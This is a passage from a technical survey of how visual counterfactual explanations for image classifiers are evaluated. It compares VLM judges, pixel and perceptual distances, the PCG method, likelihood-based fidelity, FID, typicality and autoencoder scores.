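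Testing a counterfactual on a separately trained copy of the classifier can expose changes that depend on one particular set of weights. It doesn't establish the true label, because the copy may also have learned to treat a tag as evidence of a smile. A copy that shares this shortcut is still useful for checking faithfulness, since an explanation should reveal the shortcut. The paper's comparison may favour its own method, which uses another imitation of the classifier to search for counterfactuals.

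### People and vision-language models as judges

Some researchers now use vision-language models in place of human judges. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* had GPT-4o rate images from 1 to 10 for validity, sparsity, proximity and realism, then averaged the four ratings. The paper's own method scored highest on seven of eight datasets. However, an image can have a high average even if the change of class failed. An image with 4 for validity and 10 for everything else would score 8.5, close to the method's 8.55 for smiles on CelebA-HQ.

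Such a judge matches people better on some questions than on others. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of the internal workings of image generators, compared a vision-language model with human annotators. In four of the five experiments with three annotators, the model's answers matched a person's about as often as two people's answers matched each other. But when the question was whether an edit had removed a reflection, the model labelled it as removed in 16 of 85 images in one set, compared with 44 for the annotator. A judge that misses such changes could also misjudge a counterfactual.

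The method in *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) edits a road scene one object at a time until a classifier changes its answer from "stop" to "move". Volunteers looked at the sequence of images and marked the point where they thought the label should change. They also judged whether the final image had noticeable artefacts.

| Classifier | Edits before the classifier's answer changed | Edits before people thought it should |
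|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.22 | 2.21 |
| ConvNeXt | 7.35 | 2.27 |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 |
| Swin | 6.31 | 2.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 |

In one scene, a car blocked the road. People thought the label should change to "move" once the car was removed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a vision-language model used here as a classifier, changed its label at that point. DenseNet changed its label only after six edits, which also removed a pavement and a building. By then the image contained visible errors, so the new label may have depended on those errors.

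Here the true label has changed but the classifier's answer has not, which is the reverse of an adversarial example. Target accuracy counts such an image as a failure, even though it shows that removing the car was not enough to change DenseNet's answer. The comparison between classifiers is less certain, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet also helped to plan the edits, which may have favoured classifiers from the same family.

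## Measuring closeness

A distance measures the difference between two images as a single number. A search for a counterfactual or adversarial example uses that number to choose which changed image to return, and researchers use it to compare methods. Which changed image is closer to the original can depend on the distance used. Freiesleben reports that researchers in both fields consider the choice of distance an open problem.

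### Four pixel distances

The usual pixel distances all start from the differences between corresponding pixel values:

- L0 is the number of values that differ.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute differences.
- L2, the Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- L∞ is the largest absolute difference.

Take a greyscale image of 10 by 10 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. A faint change raises every pixel by 0.02. A patch change raises each pixel in a 2-by-2 block by 0.4 and leaves the other 96 unchanged.

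| Distance | Faint change | Patch change | Closer to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 100 | 4 | Patch |
| L1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | Patch |
| L2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Faint |
| L∞ | 0.02 | 0.4 | Faint |

The ranking reverses between L1 and L2 because L2 squares the differences. Each pixel in the patch changes 20 times as much as a pixel in the faint version, so it counts 400 times as much. A viewer would see the patch immediately but probably miss the faint change. The faint change suits an attacker, but an explanation needs a change that a person can see and locate. Minimising L2 or L∞ can therefore favour the image that is less useful as an explanation.

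The patch is closer under L1 only because of the numbers chosen. If the patch rose by 0.6, its L1 distance would be 2.4 and the faint change would be closer. At realistic sizes, the comparison is even less favourable to the patch. In a 64-by-64 colour photograph, shifting all 12,288 values by 0.007 gives an L1 distance of 86. Adding a pair of glasses that covers 300 pixels and changes all three colour values in each by 0.5 gives 450. Of the four distances, only L0 ranks the glasses as closer, because they change 900 values and the shift changes 12,288.

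L0 counts changed pixels, so it treats one changed pixel as a smaller change than an added pair of glasses, even if the pixel is glaring. A gradient search also cannot use L0 directly, because a count does not change smoothly. Freiesleben notes that researchers have successfully used both L0 and L1 for sparse counterfactuals and for imperceptible attacks.

### Perceptual distances

Pixel distances also ignore how pixels combine into a picture. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, give the example of blur, which changes a picture's appearance a lot but its L2 distance only a little. They proposed LPIPS, the perceptual distance that Väth and colleagues used for their diffusion counterfactuals. It passes both images through a trained network and compares the activations, the values that the network computes at its intermediate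 layers:

d(x, x′) = Σ_j (1/n_j) · Σ_p ‖w_j ⊙ (a_jp(x) − a_jp(x′))‖²

Here a_jp(x) is the list of activations in layer j at position p, and n_j is the number of positions in that layer. The list w_j gives each kind of activation a weight, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements. In most of them, a person saw a small image patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. Distances based on network activations agreed with these choices much better than older measures did, across several network designs. A network with random weights did much worse than trained ones, so the agreement depends on training.

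These judgements concern a narrow kind of similarity. Zhang and colleagues used patches of 64 by 64 pixels to focus people on low-level appearance. They also point out that similarity depends on context, since a red circle resembles a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape. LPIPS therefore estimates how different two images look, but not whether the difference matters to a decision about glasses.

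Väth and colleagues recommend LPIPS over pixel distances because it fits human perception better. In their results, LPIPS and the pixel distances L1 and L2 often gave similar rankings. The robust classifier's images were furthest from the originals by all three measures, and the random network's were nearest. The main exception was SimCLR, whose images were second nearest by L1 and L2 but second furthest by LPIPS.

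### Attacks on the distance itself

LPIPS relies on an ordinary network, so small, well-chosen changes can mislead it as they mislead a classifier. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for the changes that moved the network's activations most, while altering each pixel value by at most 0.05, which is nearly imperceptible. Almost all the altered images had an LPIPS distance of more than 0.5 from their originals, which is supposed to mean that people can see the difference.

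LPIPS can rate very different images as close and slightly altered images as far apart. *E-LPIPS* (2019) describes a search that keeps the LPIPS distance small while pulling an image towards an unrelated one. The search moved images about five times as far in L2 as it could under a more robust distance, which compares the images under many random transformations. Changes with a small L2 size also pushed one version of LPIPS to 3.12 times the average distance between different images in the dataset. *LipSim* (2023) reports that DreamSim, a newer distance, is also vulnerable. An attack of L2 size 1 raised the average DreamSim distance between an image and its altered copy from 0 to 0.6.

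A counterfactual search that minimises LPIPS is exposed mainly to the first error described in *E-LPIPS*, because it looks for images with a small LPIPS distance, including those whose distance is wrongly small. Basing the distance on a more accurate classifier does not necessarily help, since *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) notes that agreement with human judgements can fall as the network's classification accuracy rises.

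Ghazanfari and colleagues therefore trained a robust version of LPIPS, called R-LPIPS, on adversarially altered patches. In one test, an attack on one of the two distorted patches reduced agreement with people from 83.5% to 68.4% for LPIPS and from 83.0% to 74.8% for R-LPIPS. R-LPIPS also gave very small distances to the nearly identical images that had fooled LPIPS.

That is the right answer for a measure of visible difference, but Freiesleben objects that it does not help exclude adversarial examples that look like the original. He adds that one high-level feature may respond to several unrelated things, so a distance between such features may also lack a clear meaning.

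### Distances between codes

A search through a generator can measure distance between codes instead of images. The simplest choice is the Euclidean distance, but equal steps in the space of codes, called the latent space, can have very different effects on the image. Raising one number in the code by 1 might slightly brighten the background, while raising another by 1 might turn a cat into a dog, even though the Euclidean distance is 1 in both cases.

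One can correct this by measuring each small step in the code by how much it changes the generated image. This gives what is called a pullback metric. It still needs a distance between images, so one again has to choose between comparing pixels and comparing network features.

Zaher and colleagues compared four ways of measuring closeness by drawing paths between pairs of images. A straight line in the latent space passed through warped animals of ambiguous class. Paths based on pixel differences blended features of both animals. Paths based on the features of an ordinary network were better but still showed fading and sudden jumps. The smoothest paths used the features of a robust network.

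### Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics

A geodesic is a shortest path under a given distance, like a great-circle route on a globe. Zaher and colleagues' method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), looks for such a path from the original image to an image in the target class. It uses a generator, an encoder that finds the code for a real photograph, the classifier to be explained, and a separate robust network that supplies the distance.

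The robust network is a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of up to L2 size 3. PCG reads its activations at several depths. For a tiny change v to an image, the squared length is

Σ_k (1/N_k) · ‖J_k v‖²

where J_k v is the resulting change in the activations of layer k, and N_k is their number, so that large layers do not dominate. A change is long if the robust network responds to it strongly and short if the network hardly responds.

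#### The path and the two phases

Suppose the original shows a cat and the target class is "dog". PCG encodes the cat and an arbitrary photograph of a dog, then places a row of codes on the straight line between them. With 10 steps, the energy of the path is

E = (10/2) · Σ_i Σ_k (1/N_k) · ‖h_k(g(z_(i+1))) − h_k(g(z_i))‖²

where z_i is the code at point i, g is the generator and h_k gives the activations of layer k. Squaring penalises large jumps. If a path of total length L has ten equal steps, its energy is L²/2, but if it covers the same length in one jump, its energy is ten times as high.

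The first phase holds both ends fixed and adjusts the points between them for 200 steps to reduce the energy. This produces a short, even path from the cat to the dog.

The second phase runs for 300 steps and also lets the dog end move. It minimises E + λ · loss, where the loss is high if the classifier does not assign the endpoint to "dog". Since an even path has energy L²/2, this is Wachter's objective again, with half the squared path length as the distance. The weight λ starts at 0.0001 and rises fivefold every 50 steps, so the search first shortens the path and later gives priority to reaching the target class.

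At the same intervals, PCG re-anchors the path. It checks which points the classifier labels "dog" and makes the one closest to the cat the new endpoint. For example, if points 7 to 10 are all "dog", point 7 may become the endpoint. PCG then discards points 8 to 10 and inserts new points to restore the original number. Repeating this moves the endpoint towards the cat while keeping it in the target class.

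#### Results

Zaher and colleagues compared PCG with four searches that adjust a single code. REVISE combines a pixel distance with the classification loss, while VSGD uses only the classification loss. RSGD scales its steps by the change in the pixels, and RSGD-C scales them by the change in the features of the classifier being explained. The table gives average distances from the original photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. The scales differ between columns.

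| Method | L1 | L2 | Ordinary features | Robust features | LPIPS | R-LPIPS | Class changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 1.20 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 2.70 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 98% |
| VSGD | 1.31 | 1.49 | 1.60 | 2.90 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 92% |
| RSGD | 0.85 | 1.32 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 96% |
| RSGD-C | 0.93 | 1.45 | 0.65 | 1.75 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 94% |
| PCG | 0.79 | 1.14 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 95% |

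As in the ten-by-ten image, the ranking depends on the distance used. REVISE is the closest to the originals by L2 and also changes the class most often, but by robust features it is almost nine times as far from them as PCG. The ranking also reverses on human faces, where REVISE scores 0.32 and PCG 0.72 by L2, but 2.78 and 0.22 by robust features. On plant leaves, REVISE scores 0.38 and PCG 0.56 by L2, but 2.87 and 0.20 by robust features.

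Each method does well on the distance it minimises, which partly explains PCG's lead on robust features. Zaher and colleagues reduced this advantage by measuring with a different robust network from the one that guides the search. PCG also leads on L1, ordinary features and LPIPS, which it does not minimise. However, the two feature distances use the network's rates of change at the original image, which are accurate only for small changes, not for one as large as turning a cat into a dog.

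Some of the reported figures are hard to reconcile. PCG scores 0.74 for landing among real images of the target class in the main comparison, but 0.42 in a later one that includes the same default configuration. Both scores are far above those of the other methods, so the discrepancy doesn't change the ranking.

### Can a distance separate explanations from attacks?

Zaher and colleagues argue, contrary to Browne and Swift, that a robust distance can separate explanations from attacks if the search is properly guided, and they offer PCG as evidence. Their results support PCG as a whole more strongly than they support this claim about the distance.

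PCG differs from the four other searches in its starting point as well as its distance. The others start from the original image and have to reach the target class, where they can stop at the first image that fools the classifier. PCG starts from a real photograph of a dog and moves back towards the original image of a cat. Zaher and colleagues call this starting point critical. To isolate the effect of the distance, one would have to start REVISE from the same dog photograph, or run PCG with the features of an ordinary network.

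There is also a problem with their claim that the robust distance heavily penalizes adversarial directions, which robust training suppresses. The formula measures changes in the robust network's activations, so if training has made those activations insensitive to some kind of noise, adding that noise barely increases the distance. An image altered invisibly to fool only the explained classifier should therefore be very close to the original under this distance, as it is under R-LPIPS. More likely, the generator and the starting photograph keep such images out.

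A low robust distance does rule out another kind of failure, in which an image changes visibly without becoming a convincing member of the target class. This probably happened to the other methods' images. Their R-LPIPS distances from the originals were 0.53 to 0.79, whereas invisible changes get small values.

A further experiment by Zaher and colleagues suggests that the classifier matters as much as the distance. VSGD has no distance term, but its average LPIPS distance fell from 0.89 to 0.41 when they used it to explain a robust classifier instead of an ordinary one. The robust classifier's images still had irregular fur and were further from the originals than PCG's, which averaged 0.23 with an ordinary classifier. This fits Freiesleben's view that adversarial results come partly from what the classifier has failed to learn, but replacing the classifier doesn't help someone who needs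 to explain the old one.

The quality of PCG's distance also depends on its robust network and its generator. The robust network resists changes only up to a certain size, around images like those it was trained on. Zaher and colleagues warn that the distance may lose its meaning when a path leaves that region or when the generator produces a different kind of image. A PCG search takes 3.4 minutes per image on a high-end graphics processor, about twice as long as VSGD but less than RSGD's 5.7 minutes.

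### Closest or close enough

Freiesleben requires the closest alternative because a more distant one may include needless changes, such as lighter hair when adding glasses to the face would be enough to change its class. In his view, anyone who accepts a more distant alternative either overlooks a better explanation or admits that the distance measure does not fully reflect what is relevant.

Pixel distances tend to favour faint noise over a visible change such as adding a pair of glasses. Even PCG does not return the closest image its own search can find. Zaher and colleagues compared several settings of the weight λ, using only images that reached the target class under every setting. A constant weight of 0.0001 gave an average R-LPIPS distance of 0.03, while PCG's rising schedule gave 0.13. The closer images were less like real members of the target class, scoring 14.9 on a robust version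 of FID, where lower is better, compared with 9.5 for the rising schedule.

The small constant weight also left only 37% of all endpoints in the target class, compared with 95% for the schedule. Much larger weights kept more endpoints in the class but moved the images further from the originals. A user who asks only for the smallest distance may therefore get a less convincing image, or no valid image.

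A bound on the distance avoids this but allows needless changes and several different answers. Zaher and colleagues ran PCG 15 times on each image, each time with a different starting photograph. When they turned cats into dogs, the two most different results for the same cat were on average 0.17 apart by LPIPS. That is much less than the usual variation among dogs, but not negligible compared with the 0.24 between a typical PCG counterfactual and its original. Some of what a viewer sees in one result may come from the dog in the starting photograph.

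Freiesleben is concerned about needless changes, and one can test for them without finding the global minimum. Starting from a readable counterfactual, one undoes each visible change separately and reruns the classifier. Suppose the counterfactual adds glasses to a face and also lightens its dark hair. If the face is still labelled "glasses" after only the hair is changed back, the lighter hair was unnecessary and should be removed. PCG's re-anchoring cannot do this reliably, because it moves back along a single path on which both changes may fade together.

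When either of two changes would be enough alone to change the classification, the explanation left after the test depends on which change is undone first. Showing both versions is then more informative. User studies are needed to determine whether people learn more from the smallest visible change or from a slightly larger one.

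## Measuring fidelity

Undoing changes one at a time shows which are needed to change the label, but an image with only necessary changes can still be unrealistic. Vaeth and colleagues check for this by scoring each image by its likelihood, the density that a generator trained on real images assigns to it. The score can expose added noise, but tests on several kinds of generator show that it is also higher for blank, blurred or simplified images.

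### Bits per dimension

The probability of any particular image is extremely small, so researchers work with logarithms. For an image with D pixel values, the usual unit is bits per dimension:

bpd(x) = −log₂ P(x) / D

P(x) is the probability that the generator produces exactly this image, with every pixel value rounded to one of 256 levels. A lower value of −log₂ P(x) means a more probable image. This value is roughly the number of bits the image would take up under lossless compression tuned to that generator.

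Vaeth and colleagues report how many extra bits per dimension the changed image needs compared with its original:

extra bits = (log₂ P(x) − log₂ P(x′)) / D

A counterfactual explanation should need about as many bits as the original image, and an adversarial example should need many more. The difference, measured in bits per dimension, is negative when the changed image is more probable than the original. Small differences correspond to huge probability ratios. In a 64-by-64 colour photograph, 0.1 extra bits per dimension adds up to 1,229 bits, which makes the changed image about 10³⁷⁰ times less probable than the original.

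A diffusion model can arrive at the same image through countless sequences of noisy images, and an exact probability would have to include them all. Vaeth and colleagues therefore use the variational lower bound, a quantity that never exceeds the true log-likelihood. To compute it, one adds noise of many different strengths to the image and measures how badly the network predicts that noise:

log p(x) ≥ c − Σ_t w_t · E‖n − n̂(x_t)‖²

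Here x_t is the image after adding noise n of strength t, n̂(x_t) is the network's prediction of the noise, E is the average over random noise, w_t is a fixed weight and c is a constant. The formula omits a very small term for what remains of the image at the strongest noise. The bound is high when the network can easily tell the noise from the image.

The gap between the bound and the true value differs from image to image. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) shows that it grows with the network's errors on noisy versions of the image. The difference between two images' bounds therefore depends on the network's errors as well as the images' densities. Adversarial noise is unlike anything in the training data, so the network is probably less accurate on an image that contains it, and the extra bits may overstate how improbable that image is.

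The choice of log-density estimator seems to matter little for ranking a model's own output. Karczewski and colleagues trained two models on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and generated 512 images from each. Two estimates of the images' log-density correlated at 0.996 for one model and 0.999 for the other.

Comparisons between papers are less reliable. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, warn that preprocessing, the conversion from densities to probabilities and the type of estimator can each shift results by 0.5 bits per dimension or more. Their network, which outputs an estimated log-density directly, scored 50,000 images in 12 seconds, whereas a conventional diffusion network needed over three hours. This is fast enough to check the realism of every finished counterfactual, provided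 that the score measures realism.

### FID and single images

Most papers on counterfactual images report the Fréchet inception distance (FID) instead. According to *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, DiME introduced FID-based measures for counterfactual images, and ACE, FastDiME and several other methods followed. FID passes two sets of images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and records a list of features for each image. It then compares the averages of the two sets and the way their features vary:

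FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the lists of average features for the two sets, S₁ and S₂ are their covariance matrices, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations.

A set of images can have a perfect FID even if some of them are unrealistic. Suppose the FID is computed from a single feature, which follows a bell curve in real images, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a set of changed images, 96% have the value 0, 2% have the value 5 and 2% have the value −5. This set also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its FID is zero. Yet fewer than one real image in a million is as far from the mean as the changed images with values of 5 or −5.

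The FID formula is not useful for judging a single image. One image has no spread, so its score is (x − m₁)² + s₁², which is lowest when the image's feature x equals the average m₁. An unusual but genuine photograph would therefore score worse than a fake whose feature is close to the average. Vaeth and colleagues reject FID and similar measures for individual examples and use likelihood instead.

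*What makes an image realistic?* (2024) raises a more general objection to comparing distributions. A difference of zero between two distributions guarantees perfect realism, but this measure corresponds to an ideal observer with unlimited examples, while someone who receives a counterfactual explanation may see only one.

### The densest point of a Gaussian

Likelihood does score single images, but an image can have a very high density and still be unlike any sample. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a 32-by-32 colour image, shows why. Each value comes independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the log-density is

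log p(x) = constant − ‖x‖²/2

The density is highest at the centre, where every value is 0. In a typical sample, ‖x‖² is close to 3,072, because each squared value averages 1. The log-density at the centre is therefore higher than at a typical sample by about 1,536 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which is 2,216 bits, or 0.72 bits per dimension.

However, samples almost never fall near the centre. Their distances from it cluster around √3,072, or 55.4, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. The chance of a sample landing within half the usual distance is below 10⁻⁴²⁴. The density at half the distance is about 10⁵⁰⁰ times higher, but a ball with half the radius has about 10⁹²⁵ times less volume, which more than offsets the higher density.

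If the values are pixel brightnesses measured from mid-grey, the samples look like static and the centre is a plain grey square. If a fidelity condition requires a density of at least ε and admits typical samples, it must also admit the grey square.

### Which images get high densities

Real generators show a similar pattern. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles. New CIFAR-10 images needed 3.464 bits per dimension on average. Photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset needed only 2.389, although the model was not trained on any. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing needed 2.958 bits per dimension for new clothing pictures and 1.833 for handwritten digits.

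Histograms showed that the whole set of house numbers had shifted to higher likelihoods, so a few outliers cannot explain the result. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with a variational autoencoder and with PixelCNN, which generates an image one pixel at a time. A Glow model trained on CelebA, the face collection that Vaeth and colleagues used, also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than faces. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods than house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to the variances of the datasets.

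Karczewski and colleagues searched for the images to which a diffusion model gives the highest density. Such a model normally adds fresh random noise at each step of generation. They stopped adding noise from a chosen point onwards, which steers generation towards denser regions. On CIFAR-10, the resulting images had a higher density than all 512 ordinary samples used for comparison, whichever point they chose.

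The images were unrealistic. They were blank when the noise stopped early, looked like cartoons when it stopped midway, although the training data contained no cartoons, and were blurred when it stopped late. Karczewski and colleagues also blurred photographs of faces, and the likelihood rose every time, with larger increases for stronger blur. Across 1,344 images at seven levels of blur, the model's log-likelihood had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image, measured by compressed file size. Six of the seven levels involved some blur, so the correlation among unblurred photographs may be weaker.

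Genuine photographs also differ enormously in probability density. Guth and colleagues estimated the log-density of 50,000 test photographs from ImageNet, in greyscale at 64 by 64 pixels. The highest density was about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times the lowest, a range of 11.4 bits per dimension. The photographs with the highest density showed small objects on blank, often white backgrounds, while those with the lowest were full of fine texture. Changing the brightness made little difference to the density, but raising the contrast lowered it.

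These estimates seem to be consistent across training runs. When Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 images, the networks gave nearly the same log-density to each image. This rules out much of the random variation, but both networks could still share an error. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) similarly finds that all its base models give their lowest density to the same CIFAR-10 training image. It lists several explanations for why simple images get higher densities, including the architecture of normalising flows and the images' low complexity.

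The problem extends beyond still pictures. *The (Butter)fly Dream* (2026) fitted densities to a visual model's responses to real sequences, then tried to use those densities to detect sequences generated by world models, which predict how a scene will continue. The detection scores were 0.56 to 0.69, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In some settings they fell below 0.5, so the generated sequences counted as more typical than the real ones. The paper suggests that smooth, simplified sequences can have high density, but it does not treat the result as evidence against such detectors in general.

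Likelihood is therefore better for detecting added noise than lost detail in a counterfactual. If a method adds glasses and also smooths the skin or softens the contrast, these other changes raise the image's likelihood and can hide the drop caused by a broken frame. Vaeth and colleagues generated faces with added glasses that their diffusion model estimated to be more probable, on average, than the originals. This may be because the glasses were realistic or because the pictures were smoother.

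Comparing each image with its original removes much of the variation in complexity between photographs, but not the effect of smoothing. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) controls for complexity more closely. It changes the spatial or physical arrangement of a scene by reflecting elements already in it, which leaves the coarse image statistics largely intact, and then compares the model's prediction errors on each pair. This control is not possible when the edit adds glasses, because the frame adds new edges.

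Noise may be harder to detect in some photographs than in others. Guth and colleagues measured how many directions an image can change slightly in while staying in a region of similar density. Textured images had nearly as many such directions as pixels, even for fairly large changes, while simple images had far fewer. Faint adversarial noise should therefore take more bits to encode in a clear sky than in gravel. The finding also complicates the idea that images lie on a single thin manifold, since the region around some photographs is hardly thin.

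### Changing the coordinates

A perfect generator would not remove the difficulty, according to Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. A density measures probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the coordinates that describe the image. If an invertible function f rewrites x as f(x), the new density is

p(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|

where J(x) is the matrix of f's rates of change at x, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches a small volume there. Stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing a region raises it, but neither changes which images the region contains.

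A single pixel can show the effect. Suppose its brightness x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so bright values are more common. We could store x² or x⁴ instead and recover x exactly from either.

| Stored value | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

The bright pixel is nine times as dense as the dark one in the first row, equally dense in the second and far less dense in the third. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak assumptions, a suitable function can make the density uniform in any number of dimensions or give each image any chosen density.

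One argument against using likelihood to detect anomalies is that, with unlimited data, a test should give the same answer in any coordinates that preserve the image's information, because the photographed object stays the same. Pixel values may be a natural choice of coordinates, but researchers already train models on other representations, and the density itself cannot justify choosing one over another.

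The comparison with the original image x depends somewhat less on the choice of coordinates. Changing coordinates with a function f adds log₂(|det J(x′)| / |det J(x)|) / D to the extra bits per dimension, where J is the Jacobian of f. This term is zero if f merely rescales the pixels, and small if x and x′ are so close that f stretches space almost equally at both. It may be larger for a visible change, such as adding a pair of glasses.

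### Typicality and randomness

One response to the Gaussian example is to accept an image only if its log-density is close to the average for the distribution, which rules out unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. Le Lan and Dinh describe this typicality test, which Nalisnick and others proposed in later work. The grey square fails the test because its log-density is 0.72 bits per dimension away from the average.

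An absurd image can still easily pass the test. In the Gaussian example, the log-density depends only on ‖x‖², so an image in which one value is 55.4 and all the others are 0 has almost exactly the average log-density, even though no sample would look like that. Le Lan and Dinh add that the test fails under a change of coordinates that makes the density uniform, because every image then passes.

Typicality suits photographs even less well. The scores of samples from the Gaussian differ by only about 0.02 bits per dimension, so an unusual score is easy to spot. The scores of the photographs that Guth and colleagues tested were spread over 11.4 bits per dimension, and a range of scores wide enough to include most of those photographs would also include many poor images.

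*What makes an image realistic?* proposes to ask instead whether an image could plausibly be a random draw from the distribution. The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures an object by its shortest complete description. The randomness deficiency of x is roughly

−log₂ P(x) − K(x)

where K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that produces x. For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, every sequence has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the first term is always 1,000 bits. Most sequences have no description much shorter than that, and their deficiency is near zero. A sequence that alternates between heads and tails has a very short program, so its deficiency is close to 1,000 bits. Neither likelihood nor typicality can tell the alternating sequence from the rest.

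*The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) uses the same alternating example and defines realism using a critic that gives each individual image a deficiency score. A universal critic combines all the critics that a computer could run, so an image that satisfies it should also satisfy a weaker one, such as a human observer. But no program can compute K(x) in general, so any practical critic is an approximation, and its quality again depends on which regularities it can detect.

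### Density within the target class

None of these measures tests whether the image belongs to the target class. A realistic four that the classifier labels a nine is an on-manifold adversarial example, and its overall density can be as high as that of any other four. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore define a plausible counterfactual as a draw from the distribution of real images within the target class.

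Bayes' theorem shows what this adds:

p(x|y) = p(y|x) · p(x) / p(y)

p(x|y) is the density of x within class y, p(x) is its overall density, and p(y) is the share of all images that belong to class y. The remaining term, p(y|x), is the probability that the true label of x is y. It describes the world, or the judgement of competent people, not the output of the classifier being examined.

Suppose one digit in ten is a nine, so p(y) = 0.1. If a four misread as a nine has a 1% probability of truly being a nine, its density among nines is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 times its overall density. For a genuine nine with a 90% probability, the density among nines is 0.9/0.1 = 9 times the overall density. If the two images have equal overall densities, the genuine nine's density among nines is 90 times that of the misread four. This version of fidelity therefore depends on the true label, which the definitions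 of Vaeth and colleagues leave out.

The true label can easily have almost no effect on the total score. A factor of 90 is about 6.5 bits, or only 0.008 bits per dimension for a 28-by-28 digit. In the experiment by Nalisnick and colleagues, a model trained on pictures of clothing scored handwritten digits over 1.1 bits per dimension higher than new pictures of clothing. A little blur could probably raise the score enough to offset a wrong class. The class term can raise the score by no more than a factor of 1/p(y), which here is 10, or 3.3 bits.

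Dividing p(x|y) by p(x) gives p(y|x)/p(y), which isolates the class term. A change of coordinates affects both densities equally, so it cancels out. But the ratio no longer measures realism, and estimating it from two generators is sensitive to small errors. In a 64-by-64 colour image, an error of 0.001 bits per dimension in either density adds up to 12 bits, nearly twice the difference between the misread four and the genuine nine. It seems safer to test realism with one measure and class membership with another, such as human judgement or an oracle classifier.

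*Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) used one pretrained model to estimate log p(x|y) and log p(x) for every ImageNet image, then ranked the images in each class by a score that balances the two with an adjustable power ω. The top-ranked photographs of hammerhead sharks had fairly simple compositions at low ω, and included more complex scenes and features representative of the class at higher ω. The paper presents this as an exploratory analysis, with a few illustrative examples.

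Scoring a counterfactual by its density within the target class penalizes a four that the classifier misreads as a nine, as does Leemann and colleagues' requirement that the true label change. The density score therefore suits a user who wants a convincing nine better than a developer looking for the classifier's mistakes.

### Autoencoders

Researchers have also tried to measure fidelity without estimating a density. Van Looveren and Klaise, whose prototype method produced the readable fives and sixes, proposed IM1 and IM2. Both use autoencoders, which rebuild images best when those images resemble their training set. One autoencoder, AE_t, trains only on the target class, another, AE_o, only on the original class, and a third, AE, on all classes:

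IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_t(x′)‖² / ‖x′ − AE_o(x′)‖²

IM2 = ‖AE_t(x′) − AE(x′)‖² / ‖x′‖₁

Here ‖x′‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel values. In practice, a small constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. Lower scores are better.

IM1 is low when the target-class autoencoder reconstructs the image better than the original-class one does. It should therefore be high for a nine with faint noise that is classified as a seven, because the image still looks like a nine. Simple images are easier for both autoencoders to reconstruct, and taking a ratio cancels some of that advantage. But the ratio also hides overall quality. A ruined image with a target-class error of 50 and an original-class error of 100 gets a better score (0.5) than a fairly good image with errors of 2 and 3 (0.67).

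IM2 compares two reconstructions with each other, never with the image. If both autoencoders discard the same noise or rebuild the same blank picture, the numerator is small. This may be why IM2 rated an almost black image better than a legible eight in the tests by Hvilshøj and colleagues. The denominator also depends on how the pixels are stored. For a digit with 100 white pixels and 684 black ones, the absolute pixel values sum to 100 if black is 0 and white is 1, but 392 if black is −0.5 and white is 0.5. Switching to the second scale would cut IM2 to about a quarter of its value for the same picture and reconstructions.

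### Distance to real images

Altmeyer and colleagues measure implausibility as the average distance from the counterfactual to a sample of training images in the target class. An earlier measure used only the distance to the nearest image, which might be an outlier. However, the average gives better scores to images in the middle of the class. In the Gaussian example, the grey centre is about 55 from a typical sample, while two samples are usually about 78 apart. The centre therefore counts as more plausible than a genuine sample, as it does under likelihood.

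Distance to training images is also insensitive to faint noise. If a bare face is at a Euclidean distance of 20 from a photograph with glasses, adding noise of length 0.36 at right angles to the difference between the two images raises the distance to only 20.003. The adversarial image still scores badly, but only because the bare face was already far from the faces with glasses. Adding the same noise to a face that really had glasses would barely change its score.

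### Connection to correctly classified data

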